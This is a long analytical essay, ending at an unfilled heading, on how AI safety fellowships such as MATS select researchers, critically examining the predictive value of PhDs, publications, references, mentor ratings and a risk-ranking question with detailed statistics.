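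For dangerous-capability evaluations, no grade has a large positive weight, and the soft-skills grade has a negative weight. MATS suggests that the soft-skills grade may mean different things to different streams. The group also includes streams as different as biological risks, computer security and safeguards. A biosecurity mentor may want somebody who knows biology, which none of the five grades measures. Averaging over such different preferences could easily leave little pattern.

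Each group has only 325 to 335 complete sets of grades, so the margin of error on each coefficient is, by a rough calculation, at least ±0.3. The gap between mathematics and ML engineering in interpretability is therefore probably real, but the gap between software engineering and ML engineering in control could be due to chance. The coefficients also describe what mentors chose in one round, which may differ from what makes the research go well.

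### The case for and against a doctorate

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* is perhaps the fullest case for a doctorate. Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan drafted it from conversations with Adam Gleave of the safety non-profit FAR.AI. Gleave recommends a doctorate to people who want to become research leads. He thinks someone who mainly wants to be very good at running experiments would learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

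Gleave's argument is mostly about feedback. Testing a research idea can take six months, so a person working alone for five years might test only ten. An experienced supervisor can often tell in one conversation that an idea is a dead end, and explain why. A student who brings a new idea every week could get feedback on more than 200 in the same five years. The student also has three to five years of fairly secure funding, which Gleave considers long enough for two or more ambitious projects.

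*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a former doctoral student in Germany, describes the same arrangement as a poor place to learn. Projects last months or years, the student may see a supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not know the area. The two sides roughly agree on how often the student gets advice but disagree about its value. Gleave would accept most of this as a description of a bad doctorate, since he thinks where one studies matters enormously.

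Doctoral students' freedom to choose their research also varies. Some professors hire students for a single project specified by a grant, and those students may spend years on a narrow topic they didn't choose. Even students with complete freedom may learn little about how to judge whether a result would make AI safer, a skill that Gleave says a doctorate does very little to teach.

A further objection is that the most capable models are harder to study in academia than in industry, as Lawsen (2023) notes in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Lawsen adds that doing a doctorate before checking whether one could enter a career directly looks like a mistake. The former student in Germany regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power but, when asked how much this matters overall, called it "a medium-sized deal". Academics can often demonstrate a method on a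 model with about seven billion parameters, and work on interpretability, benchmarks and breaking a model's safeguards can be cheap enough for a university.

The degree also has value as a signal. Bilal Chughtai argues in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) that large organisations that can't judge technical ability, such as government agencies, rely heavily on doctorates. The former student calls ML and AI safety "very non-credentialist" and points out that the people leading interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Both could be right, because employers who can judge a candidate's research themselves have less need to rely on a degree.

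Whether a doctorate is worth the time depends on how long useful research can still be done. In the comments on Gleave's article, one reader argued that a doctorate could be worthwhile if it tripled the quality of a person's later research, which the reader thought plausible. If the doctorate takes five years and produces nothing useful meanwhile, and research matters only for the next *T* years, then direct work is worth *T* and the doctorate is worth 3 × (*T* − 5), or nothing if *T* is below five. The doctorate is then the better choice only if *T* is more than 7.5 years, or more than 15 years if it improves later research by only half.

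Another reader objected that AI might transform the world in one year even if ten is the best guess. That is a good reason not to treat the date as fixed, but uncertainty doesn't always favour starting work at once. If *T* is equally likely to be 3 or 12, direct work is worth 7.5 on average and the doctorate 10.5, because the doctorate's large gain when *T* is 12 outweighs the total loss when *T* is 3. This result depends on the factor of three, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out that people improve in ordinary jobs, and that a student can do safety research during the doctorate or leave early, as the former student in Germany did.

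The factor would be difficult to measure because doctoral programmes select people as well as train them. Gleave finds that people without a doctorate or close mentoring often omit basic precautions, such as comparing a method with a simple alternative or repeating a run with different random numbers. When a reader objected that many supervisors teach bad methods, he replied that most students he had seen under weak supervisors became fine researchers anyway, but conceded that admissions might explain a lot of this. If people with doctorates do better research, someone choosing researchers can reasonably use the degree as evidence whether training or selection is the reason, but a student deciding whether to start a doctorate needs to know whether it would improve her own work.

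More doctorates are turning up among applicants, whichever side is right. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education of everyone who completed an application:

| MATS cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |

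The number of doctoral-level applicants rose from about 240 to about 360, while the number at bachelor's level fell from about 520 to about 450. MATS concludes instead that its applicants are becoming less formally credentialed, but that conclusion depends on summer 2026 figures that are best ignored because their categories add up to only 75%. The table covers applicants, not fellows, so it can't show whether mentors prefer doctorates. But an applicant with a bachelor's degree now competes against more people with years of research training.

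### Transfer from other sciences

MATS reports that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies (the study of conflict and defence, not computer security). Oxford AIGI, the university's AI governance initiative, invites computer scientists and people with backgrounds in engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics to apply to do technical research.

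Several well-known researchers came to AI safety from other fields. Dario Amodei studied the electrical activity of networks of nerve cells for his doctorate at Princeton. He then worked on speech recognition at Baidu and moved to Google, where he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field. Neel Nanda took a mathematics degree at Cambridge, worked on interpretability at Anthropic, and went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind.

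Nicholas Carlini came to machine learning from computer security, and his early work shows what a newcomer can contribute. In 2017 he and his supervisor at Berkeley, David Wagner, defeated ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. They designed their attacks on the assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works, as security researchers usually assume.

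Amodei had held ML jobs before he wrote about safety, Carlini learned ML during a doctorate, and Nanda joined a team of specialists. None of the three went straight from another science into a twelve-week fellowship. Their careers show that moving from another science is possible, and perhaps that it works well when an employer or university pays for the learning.

Success stories can't show how often moving into the field from another science works, because they leave out the people who tried and failed. Thirty successful former physicists could have come from 40 who tried or from 3,000, and their stories would read the same. Surveys of former fellows have a similar gap. MATS heard from 123 alumni in 2025, but the survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful people were much more likely to answer.

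Comparing physicists with computer scientists inside a fellowship wouldn't help either, because physicists who get in despite losing points for distant experience will tend to be unusually strong in other ways. Fellows' coding scores are hard to interpret for the same reason.

ARENA's last two rounds are slightly better evidence because the figures include nearly every participant. The summer 2026 group had more doctoral researchers from outside AI safety, in fields such as particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology. ARENA thinks this is probably why the group rated itself lower at the start than the January group did. In reinforcement learning, the summer group's average self-rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0, while the January group's rose from 4.0 to 7.0. In interpretability, both groups started at 3.7, but the summer group finished at 6.3 and the January group at 7.0. Scientists new to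 the field may judge their own ability more harshly, and a graded exercise at the start and end of the course would show whether they do.

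## Research ability: publications and references

Someone can know ML thoroughly and still do poor research. For example, a fellow studying whether a language model gives riskier advice to users who claim to be experts has to write good questions, run the model and notice that her script cuts off long answers. Someone also has to decide that this question is worth three months and that five similar ones aren't, and that judgment is a large part of research taste. She also has to keep working sensibly when the first result is ambiguous and her mentor is away for two weeks.

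Executing a study, choosing a good question and working independently are different abilities, and people can have one without the others. Selectors often treat a published paper as evidence of all three.

| Ability | What a first-author paper suggests | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Executing a study | Somebody finished the work to a standard that reviewers accepted | How much of it co-authors or coding agents did |
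| Choosing a good question | The question was good enough to publish | Whether the supervisor chose it |
| Working independently | Very little | How often the supervisor rescued the project |

### What a paper hides

How much a supervisor contributes varies widely, even within one programme. In a summer 2023 survey of MATS fellows reported by Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), about a quarter said they had "total creative control" over the direction of their research, another quarter had picked a project from a list or been given one, and the rest were in between. A fellow who found her own question and one who took hers from a list could have published equally good first-author papers. About half the fellows also said that their mentor discussed the project only at a high level, while the other half had mentors who discussed implementation details.

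In biology and ML, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has supervised it, but this is only a convention. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied students who combine a medical degree with a doctorate. They counted a paper as first-author only if the student's name came first, even where two people had shared the role. A student who did half the work but was listed second got no first-author credit, and the same can easily happen when a busy reviewer skims a CV. Two of the researchers, Brass and Akabas, mention that they have alternated between first and last place on many joint papers.

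The laboratory also affects how much a student publishes. Hall, O'Connell and Cook, in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (2017), think a supervisor's funding, management style and general productivity probably have a substantial influence. An applicant whose group has plenty of computing power and a backlog of half-finished projects might publish three papers in the time an equally able student elsewhere needs for one.

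Even so, at the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. MATS reports that over 60% did so the following winter.

### Predicting mentors' ratings

MATS has tried to predict its mentors' ratings from what it knew about fellows when they applied. For cohort 7.0, it used a coding score, level of education, and the number of skills each fellow had at the familiar, practised and expert levels. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. It then found the weights that best fitted each cohort's ratings. The last two columns are the author's calculations.

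| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variance explained | What random numbers would explain | Variance explained, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The original percentages are too high because MATS measured the fit on the same fellows it had used to choose the weights (an in-sample fit). A formula with as many adjustable weights as there are fellows can reproduce every rating exactly, even from random numbers. With fewer weights, the problem shrinks but doesn't go away. On average, each useless feature "explains" 1/(*n* − 1) of the variance among *n* fellows, so five useless features would explain about 9% of it among 57 people, compared with the 8% that MATS's five real features explained.

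A standard adjustment removes the part that chance would contribute:

Adjusted share = 1 − (1 − *R*²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *R*² is the original share and *k* is the number of features. For cohort 9.0 the adjusted share is 12%, which lowers the correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.34. The 0.34 estimate assumes the best possible weights, and weights learned from 55 people would probably do worse on the next cohort.

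Human reviewers seem to have supplied most of what remains. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the reviewers' four scores with a language model's counts of familiar, practised and expert skills. The reviewers' scores explained 16% of the variance in cohort 8.0 and 18% in cohort 9.0, while the counts explained 5% and 6%. After the same adjustment, the scores explained about 12% in both cohorts and the counts about 1%. MATS fairly points out that its full automated rubric, which it never ran on the older applications, might do better than the counts alone.

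It is unclear how much of the 12% comes from publications. MATS recommends keeping the question about publication record because it gave the most consistent signal across cohorts, but MATS had scored publication records in only two of the three cohorts. MATS also reports that no single feature strongly predicted the ratings in all three.

Range restriction may make applications look less useful than they are. MATS says the best it can hope for from applications is to identify the people who would do badly. We can't tell from the results whether applications do this, because MATS turned most of those people away and has no ratings for them.

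### What the ratings measure

Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, none of which directly covers choosing research questions or working independently. So a fellow who was excellent at choosing questions would get credit for it only if it raised her mentor's rating of one of those four qualities.

That may well happen, because the four ratings tend to rise and fall together. The overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of their variation and draws on all four almost equally. If the ratings were unrelated, it would account for only about 25%. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation *r*, its share would be (1 + 3*r*)/4, so a share of 60% to 69% implies correlations of roughly 0.47 to 0.59.

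This correlation could come from a halo effect, or good researchers could really tend to be good at several things. MATS could test this by having one person rate each fellow's execution and another, who hasn't seen those ratings, rate safety knowledge. If the correlation then fell sharply, much of it was probably halo. The ratings also don't quite reduce to a single score. In MATS's table, a second factor accounts for 21% to 23% of the variation, though the accompanying text gives 10% to 15%, and MATS advises against reading much into it.

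Mentor ratings are a coarse measure, which limits how well anything can predict them. Suppose that two mentors' separate ratings of the same fellows had a correlation of 0.5. Half of the variance in ratings would then come from the mentor or from luck, and even perfect knowledge of fellows' ability would explain only the other half. An application that explained 12% of the variance in ratings would therefore explain about 24% of the variance in ability. Some MATS fellows had more than one evaluation, so MATS could check how closely its mentors agree.

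Whether a predictor works can also depend on how research ability is measured. Vanderbilt University asks supervisors to rate each new biomedical PhD on ten qualities, including creativity in designing experiments, technical ability, and the ability to turn observations into a paper. In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) found that scores on the GRE, a standard American admissions test, did not predict first-author papers but did predict some of the supervisors' ratings, weakly to moderately.

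MATS also grades a research plan that fellows write during the programme. In summer 2023, the plan had to describe a threat from AI, explain how research might reduce it and propose a project, which seems a reasonable test of choosing questions. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the grades had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. The correlations between grades and whether the fellow later published were all close to zero. The graders may have been measuring something that mentors don't rate and papers don't reflect, or the grades may be mostly noise.

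### Predicting papers from papers

Publications have one advantage over mentors' ratings because a mentor's general impression can't directly inflate them. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses much the same application data to predict which fellows later published at least one paper.

| Cohort | Fellows | Published | AUC (95% interval) | AUC from random numbers (author's rough estimate) |
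|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.88) | about 0.70 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 (0.54 to 0.94) | about 0.75 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 (0.56 to 0.97) | above 0.85 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.88) | about 0.75 |

All four intervals exclude 0.5, which would normally suggest real predictive power. But 0.5 is the right comparison only when a formula predicts people it has never seen, and these AUCs are in-sample too. In cohort 9.0, MATS had nine weights to adjust and only 13 published fellows to fit. Nine columns of random numbers would typically reach about 0.75 in that situation, which is what the real features achieved. (The estimates assume five features in the first two cohorts and nine in the others. They would be somewhat lower if MATS used a method that restrains the weights.)

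MATS warns that the AUCs are probably optimistic but still calls the signal moderate. Given these numbers, there may be no signal. A fairer test would be to choose the weights using one cohort and see how well they predict publications in the next.

The cohort 8.0 group is also unusual. MATS assigned anyone who took part in several cohorts to the latest one, and 75 people appear under 8.1, which is apparently the extension. If so, the 21 people left in 8.0 are mostly fellows who did not stay on. Either way, 21 people are too few to estimate nine weights.

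Reviewers' scores for publication record contributed most to the predictions in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. Even if that result held up, it would only mean that people who have published tend to publish again. Someone with three papers knows how to write one, has co-authors and may work in an area where papers come quickly, but none of this makes AI systems safer. A fellow who spends six months building a test that an AI company then uses internally could do more for safety without publishing anything.

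To test whether papers are a good proxy for safety research, MATS would need to measure an outcome other than papers. For example, experienced researchers could read fellows' work without seeing names or venues and judge whether it changed what they would do next. MATS would also need to wait long enough before measuring. Only about one in seven fellows from cohort 9.0 had published after roughly six months, compared with 26 of the 42 from cohort 6.0 after about two years.

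### Larger samples from graduate admissions

Hall and colleagues studied all 280 students who entered a biomedical doctoral programme at the University of North Carolina from 2008 to 2010, and counted their publications up to July 2016. Fifty students had three or more first-author papers, 151 had one or two, and 79 had none. The groups did not differ detectably in GRE scores, undergraduate grades, months of previous research experience or interview scores, even though applicants typically had five half-hour interviews with faculty.

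Students with better ratings from their referees went on to write more first-author papers. Each applicant had three referees, usually former research supervisors, who rated the applicant on a five-step scale from "Exceptional" down to "Below Average". The 78 students with the best ratings wrote an average of 1.9 papers, compared with about 1.1 for the 100 students whose ratings averaged "Outstanding" or lower.

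The difference is useful but not large, because the number of papers varied widely within each group. Hall and colleagues tested seven parts of the application, and a simple correction for that many tests would leave the result for referees only just significant (7 × 0.006 = 0.042). The ratings did not detectably predict who finished the degree or how long it took.

Brass and colleagues had survey data on 4,659 graduates of American MD-PhD programmes, and fuller records for 593 students at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. The applicant data included grades, entrance-test scores, age, and the number of years between college and the programme. They avoided the in-sample problem by choosing their weights on a random 70% of people, testing those weights on the other 30%, and repeating this with new random splits.

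These data predicted none of the outcomes studied:

- finishing within eight years, or dropping out
- the number of papers from the doctorate and the standing of the journals
- choosing a medical specialty in which research is common
- ending up in a research-oriented workplace, or spending at least half of one's time on research

At the two universities, the admissions committees' overall scores didn't help. Adding the papers students had published during their doctorates didn't help predict who would end up in a research-oriented workplace either. That finding is the most directly relevant to using publications as a proxy for research ability, but only 255 people had finished training and could be included, and working somewhere research-oriented is very different from doing good research.

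Brass and colleagues also set a demanding standard for prediction, treating an AUC of 0.70 as the minimum acceptable. MATS's own application score would narrowly miss it, with an AUC of 0.68 among the applicants mentors could choose from. In the national data, average entrance-test scores differed between graduates in research-oriented workplaces and other graduates, but the two groups overlapped so much that an admissions committee could learn almost nothing about an individual from a score.

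Everyone in both studies had already been admitted. The North Carolina programme receives about 1,300 applications a year for a class of about 85, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Leaving them out can greatly lower a measured correlation. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* reports a correlation of 0.13 between an entrance test and later results among admitted students, which rises to 0.31 after a correction for selection.

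Bridgeman and Cline make this objection to Hall's study in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022). (Bridgeman works for the organisation that runs the GRE.) They note that 84% of the North Carolina students with three or more first-author papers had quantitative scores at or above the 60th percentile. But judging by the average and spread of scores, roughly three-quarters of all the students there probably did too. Their own data are more persuasive. In two selective chemistry programmes, 30% of students in the lowest quarter of quantitative scores dropped out, compared with 14% in the highest quarter, even though the correlation was only −0.18. So even when the correlation among selected students is weak, there can be a difference that an admissions committee would care about.

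Another Vanderbilt programme came closest to an experiment without this restriction. It ignored GRE scores and relied heavily on letters, personal statements and interviews. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports on the 32 students the programme admitted, whose scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. The 28 who had completed a PhD had a median of two first-author papers, the same as students admitted in the usual way.

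Among those 28, a quantitative score 20 percentile points higher was associated with 15% more papers, with an interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. Sealy and colleagues conclude that the data rule out even mild relationships, which is too strong because the interval includes 39% more papers. Still, students with low scores clearly could do well if a committee had other good reasons to admit them.

Biomedical doctorates take five or six years and AI safety fellowships take about three months, so these numbers won't apply exactly to the fellowships. They do suggest that MATS isn't the only program that has difficulty predicting performance.

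### Why employers trust references

Employers who spoke to MATS Research in late 2025 gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, than to credentials, interviews or even publications.

Employers have good reason to rely on references, because a former supervisor knows who chose the question, how often the project needed rescuing and what the candidate did when an experiment failed. A bad hire also takes up the time of supervisors, who are scarce. A referee who recommends people to the same few employers year after year has a reputation to lose, which discourages exaggeration.

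Ordinary academic letters impressed the employers much less, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) explains that applicants don't ask people who dislike them, and that many people who could write only a weak letter decline. The content of the remaining letters may depend more on the writer's personality than on the applicant's ability.

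Yet Hall's referees were largely academics of this kind, and their ratings were the only part of the application that correlated with later papers. The rating scale may explain this. Most letters for admitted students were positive, but a professor who praises every student in a letter may hesitate to tick "Exceptional" for one who is merely good. A fellowship could ask every referee for a rating on such a scale. This would take almost no extra effort and would particularly help applicants whose referees are unknown in AI safety.

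Letters from familiar referees do seem to be more useful, though. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examined admissions to economics doctorates from 2013 to 2019. Referees who wrote for several applicants had more influence than those who wrote for one, and their judgements were more informative. Reading many letters from the same referee gives a reader some idea of what that referee's praise means.

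### References at MATS

In summer 2026, streams were more likely to rank applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* gives the difference as 12.4%, presumably in percentage points. That would be a big advantage, since streams ranked only 8.6% of all applicants.

The link with later performance is much weaker. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from cohort 9.0, each with up to two referees. These are its four largest differences in either direction, apart from a category with only five fellows:

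| Type of referee | Fellows with one | Average rating with | Average rating without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 | +0.33 |
| Academic, AI or ML | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 | −0.49 |
| AI or ML industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 | −0.33 |
| Academic, other science or engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 | +0.52 |

If ratings varied about as much as in cohort 8.0, the margin of error for the AI safety referees is roughly ±0.4, so the true difference could be zero. The gap for academic ML referees is larger, but it would be rash to treat a letter from an ML professor as a bad sign. MATS compared seven types of referee, and it isn't surprising for one of seven comparisons to look significant by chance. The rows also aren't independent, since a fellow who names an ML professor as one of her two referees has only one place left for someone in AI safety.

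Two of the four ratings behind these averages are AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. People who have worked at an AI safety organisation should score well on both, however good their research is. MATS also found that whether a fellow had an AI safety referee explained no additional variance once it accounted for the reviewers' four scores.

These data don't test the employers' claim directly. MATS recorded where referees worked, not what they wrote, so a detailed warning from an AI safety researcher counts the same as a glowing recommendation. But the data do give selectors a reason not to be impressed by a referee's affiliation alone.

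### The network problem

An applicant can get a reference from an AI safety researcher only by working with one, which usually means that someone in the field has already given her a chance. A student in Berkeley or London may meet such a person at a talk. An equally good student in a country with no AI safety organisation gets her reference from a supervisor the selectors don't know, and his praise counts for less even if it is accurate.

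This disadvantage would remain even if every reference were perfectly accurate. Selectors with few places can fill them all with people whose referees they trust, and be pleased with every choice. Equally capable applicants without such referees would have little chance, and the selectors wouldn't learn from experience that they had missed anyone.

A small team making one hire may be right to accept this drawback, because it needs only one good researcher and checking an unknown candidate properly could take weeks it doesn't have. A fellowship meant to bring new people into the field has less reason to accept it, because the applicants with AI safety referees are often the ones who least need its help.

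Some employers suggested that mentors give each departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. This would give employers who have never met the mentor a clearer view of the fellow's abilities, including those that papers don't show. But if mentors fill in these forms as they have filled in MATS's, fellows who score high on one quality will mostly score high on the others, and employers will learn little beyond how much the mentor liked the fellow's work.

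## Interest in reducing risks from advanced AI

MATS's mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment", among other qualities. The term refers to what a fellow wants to achieve rather than what she can do. Advertisements call it interest, motivation or concern, and those words can mean at least four things. A person may be curious about AI safety as a subject. She may know the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and the main replies to them. She may believe that the danger is serious. Or she may choose her jobs and projects based on that belief.

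Interest in the research, knowledge of the arguments about AI risk and concern about that risk don't always occur together. A brilliant interpretability researcher might love working out what happens inside a neural network and know the arguments for catastrophe well enough to say where she thinks each one fails, but think a catastrophe extremely unlikely. A beginner might read a book, become convinced that AI could kill everyone and leave a good job to retrain, without knowing how to answer a critic of the book.

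| What "interest" may mean | The doubting researcher | The convinced beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about the subject | Strong | Weak; he would be glad if somebody else had already solved it |
| Knowledge of the arguments | Strong | Weak |
| Belief that the risk is serious | None | Strong |
| Willingness to let the belief guide her or his work | None, since she doesn't hold it | Strong |

A researcher's doubts about the risks from advanced AI matter more when the job gives her more freedom. If a team has already decided to build a tool for inspecting a model's internals, a skilled engineer who doubts the risks can build it as well as one who believes in them. A beginner can't build it yet, however much he cares about the risks. But a researcher who chooses her own projects makes many small decisions that nobody checks. She might drop a tedious test that matters for safety to pursue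 a puzzle that would make a better paper, and she has less reason to do the test if she doubts the risks.

What people do after a fellowship also matters, because a programme that trains them for AI safety loses most of its investment if they leave the field. An experienced researcher who isn't concerned about risks from advanced AI has no beliefs that would keep her there. A beginner who is concerned will probably stay, but if he misunderstands why AI might be dangerous, he could spend years on work that doesn't make it any safer.

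### What selectors accept as evidence

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, spoke to hiring managers at more than ten AI safety organisations (*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*). The managers wanted people who cared deeply about AI risk, could explain in their own terms why the work matters and, ideally, had already made career decisions because of that concern. These organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match salaries at big technology companies, so they need people with some other reason to take the job.

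Essays are the usual way to ask about motivation, but a good one mostly shows that the writer knows the arguments and can express them. The doubting researcher could write an excellent essay defending a view she doesn't hold, and somebody who has never thought about the subject could get a decent one from a language model. An interviewer who asked follow-up questions would quickly notice that the second applicant doesn't know the subject, but might not notice the researcher's doubts.

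BlueDot says that employers view completing its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, though it has an obvious incentive to say so. The time commitment would deter most people with no interest in the subject, but not a curious sceptic or an ambitious student who wants to improve her CV.

Past decisions are probably the best evidence of willingness, because someone who turned down a large salary to work on safety has already done what the employer hopes they will do again. However, some people have never had a well-paid alternative, and others, such as a graduate who supports his parents, may be unable to afford to turn one down. They may care just as much as a colleague with savings.

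### MATS's risk-ranking question

For summer 2026, MATS tried a more mechanical measure, asking applicants to rank AI risks and scoring each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. Applicants also ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as structured courses or research programmes, and said how long they had been involved. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests how well each answer predicted whether at least one stream ranked the applicant.

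| Measure | AUC, all applicants (95% interval) | AUC, Empirical applicants in Stage 3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the reference ordering | 0.646 (0.607 to 0.688) | 0.612 (0.562 to 0.661) |
| Length of involvement | 0.597 (0.549 to 0.646) | 0.573 (0.510 to 0.632) |
| Kinds of activity ticked | 0.525 (0.501 to 0.547) | 0.518 (0.494 to 0.542) |

The match score did best. Splitting applicants into five groups by score shows the size of the effect more clearly. The author calculated the last column.

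| Group | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a stream | Approximate number ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

Applicants with scores in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest. But 85% of the highest fifth were not ranked, and the correlation between score and ranking was only 0.139, so the score explained about 2% of the variance. If MATS had rejected everyone outside the highest fifth, it would have lost about two-thirds of the applicants its streams wanted. Rejecting only the lowest fifth would have removed 449 applications and lost about 17 of the wanted applicants, compared with about 38 if the same number had been rejected at random. The score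 is therefore more useful for screening out a few applicants than for choosing among the rest.

The score still seems to have predictive value among applicants who reach Stage 3, although MATS believes it has little by then. Its AUC fell from 0.646 to 0.612, well within the margins of error. An AUC of 0.612 is rather good for a single question, since the full application score, with all its grades for research and engineering, had an AUC of only 0.68 in the same group.

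The last measure had the weakest result, an AUC of 0.525. MATS describes it as a count of the programmes an applicant had been involved with, but it actually counted the categories that applicants ticked. Somebody who had completed three research programmes could have ticked the same single box as somebody who had started one. A better count is hard to produce because the form swapped two sets of questions. Applicants who ticked "research program" saw the questions about courses, and those who ticked the box for courses saw the questions about research programmes. Their lists of specific programmes are reliable only if they ticked both. The result shows that this crude count is nearly useless as a predictor, but not whether a long record of serious involvement would predict anything.

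Length of involvement was a better predictor than MATS reports. Its AUC in the full pool was 0.597, not near 0.5 as MATS says, and its interval overlaps with that of the match score. This figure covers only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants, because the rest left the question blank or gave an answer that MATS's program couldn't convert into a number of years.

### Agreement and coaching

The risk-ranking question measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference ordering. Suppose the ordering puts loss of control over AI systems first, followed by engineered pandemics, concentration of power, cyberattacks and job losses. Suppose also that applicants get 10 points for each of the ten pairs of risks they put in the same order. An applicant who has studied the subject for years and thinks concentration of power is the most urgent danger, but otherwise agrees, would score 80. Somebody who memorised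 the list the night before would score 100. (MATS's real list and formula may differ, but any score for closeness to a fixed order rewards people in this way.)

None of the four kinds of interest requires that order. The score may predict streams' choices mainly because people who have worked in AI safety tend to know its usual priorities and have the research experience that mentors want. Mentors might instead prefer people who share their views. MATS tested each measure by itself, so its analysis can't separate these explanations. Comparing applicants who had equal research grades but different match scores would begin to separate them.

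Applicants can also easily prepare for the question. They can infer what a programme considers most important from its website and its mentors' papers, or ask a friend who got in. If everybody learned the reference ordering, everybody would score 100 and the AUC would fall to 0.5. Applicants had less reason to prepare in the 2026 round, so the question may never perform as well again. MATS recommends keeping it as an effective screen that takes little effort, which is sensible as long as MATS checks each round that the question still works.

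Some people connected with MATS want it to filter more aggressively for commitment to AI safety. The analysis mentions a memo by Chris Ackerman that argues for this. The risk-ranking results are weak evidence either way, because the outcome measured was whether a mentor wanted the applicant. Testing commitment would require following people for a few years to see what they chose to work on.

### The dispute over MATS fellows

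The question of whether fellows care enough came up in the public comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post in which Kidd (2025) argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organisations. Kidd mentioned in the comments that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, was astonished and thought the quality of the median participant had obviously fallen. He wrote that by the end of a programme half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He accepted that they might be better ML researchers than the early fellows, but thought they contributed less to the field.

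Kidd replied that, in his experience, the claim about half the fellows was incorrect. He said that mentors' ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had all risen while the acceptance rate had fallen. He agreed that more mentors now care mainly about research execution and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he considered this good.

Kidd's figures don't answer Habryka's complaint very well. CodeSignal scores and job placements could rise even if no fellow could explain the case for existential risk. Mentors' ratings cover safety knowledge and mission alignment, but Habryka suspected that the averages had risen because newer mentors mostly wanted ML skill and were getting it. He also pointed out that the acceptance rate would be expected to fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons.

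Habryka's "half" has no better support, since it comes from his own conversations. Another commenter, who had been a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts, had met fellows in the eighth who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but believed that most were very concerned. In an informal poll, a significant minority of the eighth cohort seemed to have pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book on the subject, though people can be worried without buying it.

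Growth alone could explain much of the change. One commenter suggested that people who had been interested in AI safety for years were the first to apply, and that most of them have now been through the programme. Suppose 20 such people were ready for a fellowship each round. If MATS accepted all of them, they would fill two-thirds of a programme with 30 places but only a sixth of one with 120. MATS also began to recruit more widely. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS advertised the summer 2023 programme on Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, and expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. After the following winter's programme, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering.

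The dispute about fellows' knowledge would be fairly easy to settle. The former fellow proposed a test, taken without internet access, with questions such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. MATS could give it to fellows at the start and end of a programme, and ask someone who doesn't know them to mark the answers. The doubting researcher would pass easily, so the test would settle only that dispute.

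### Does it matter if researchers don't care?

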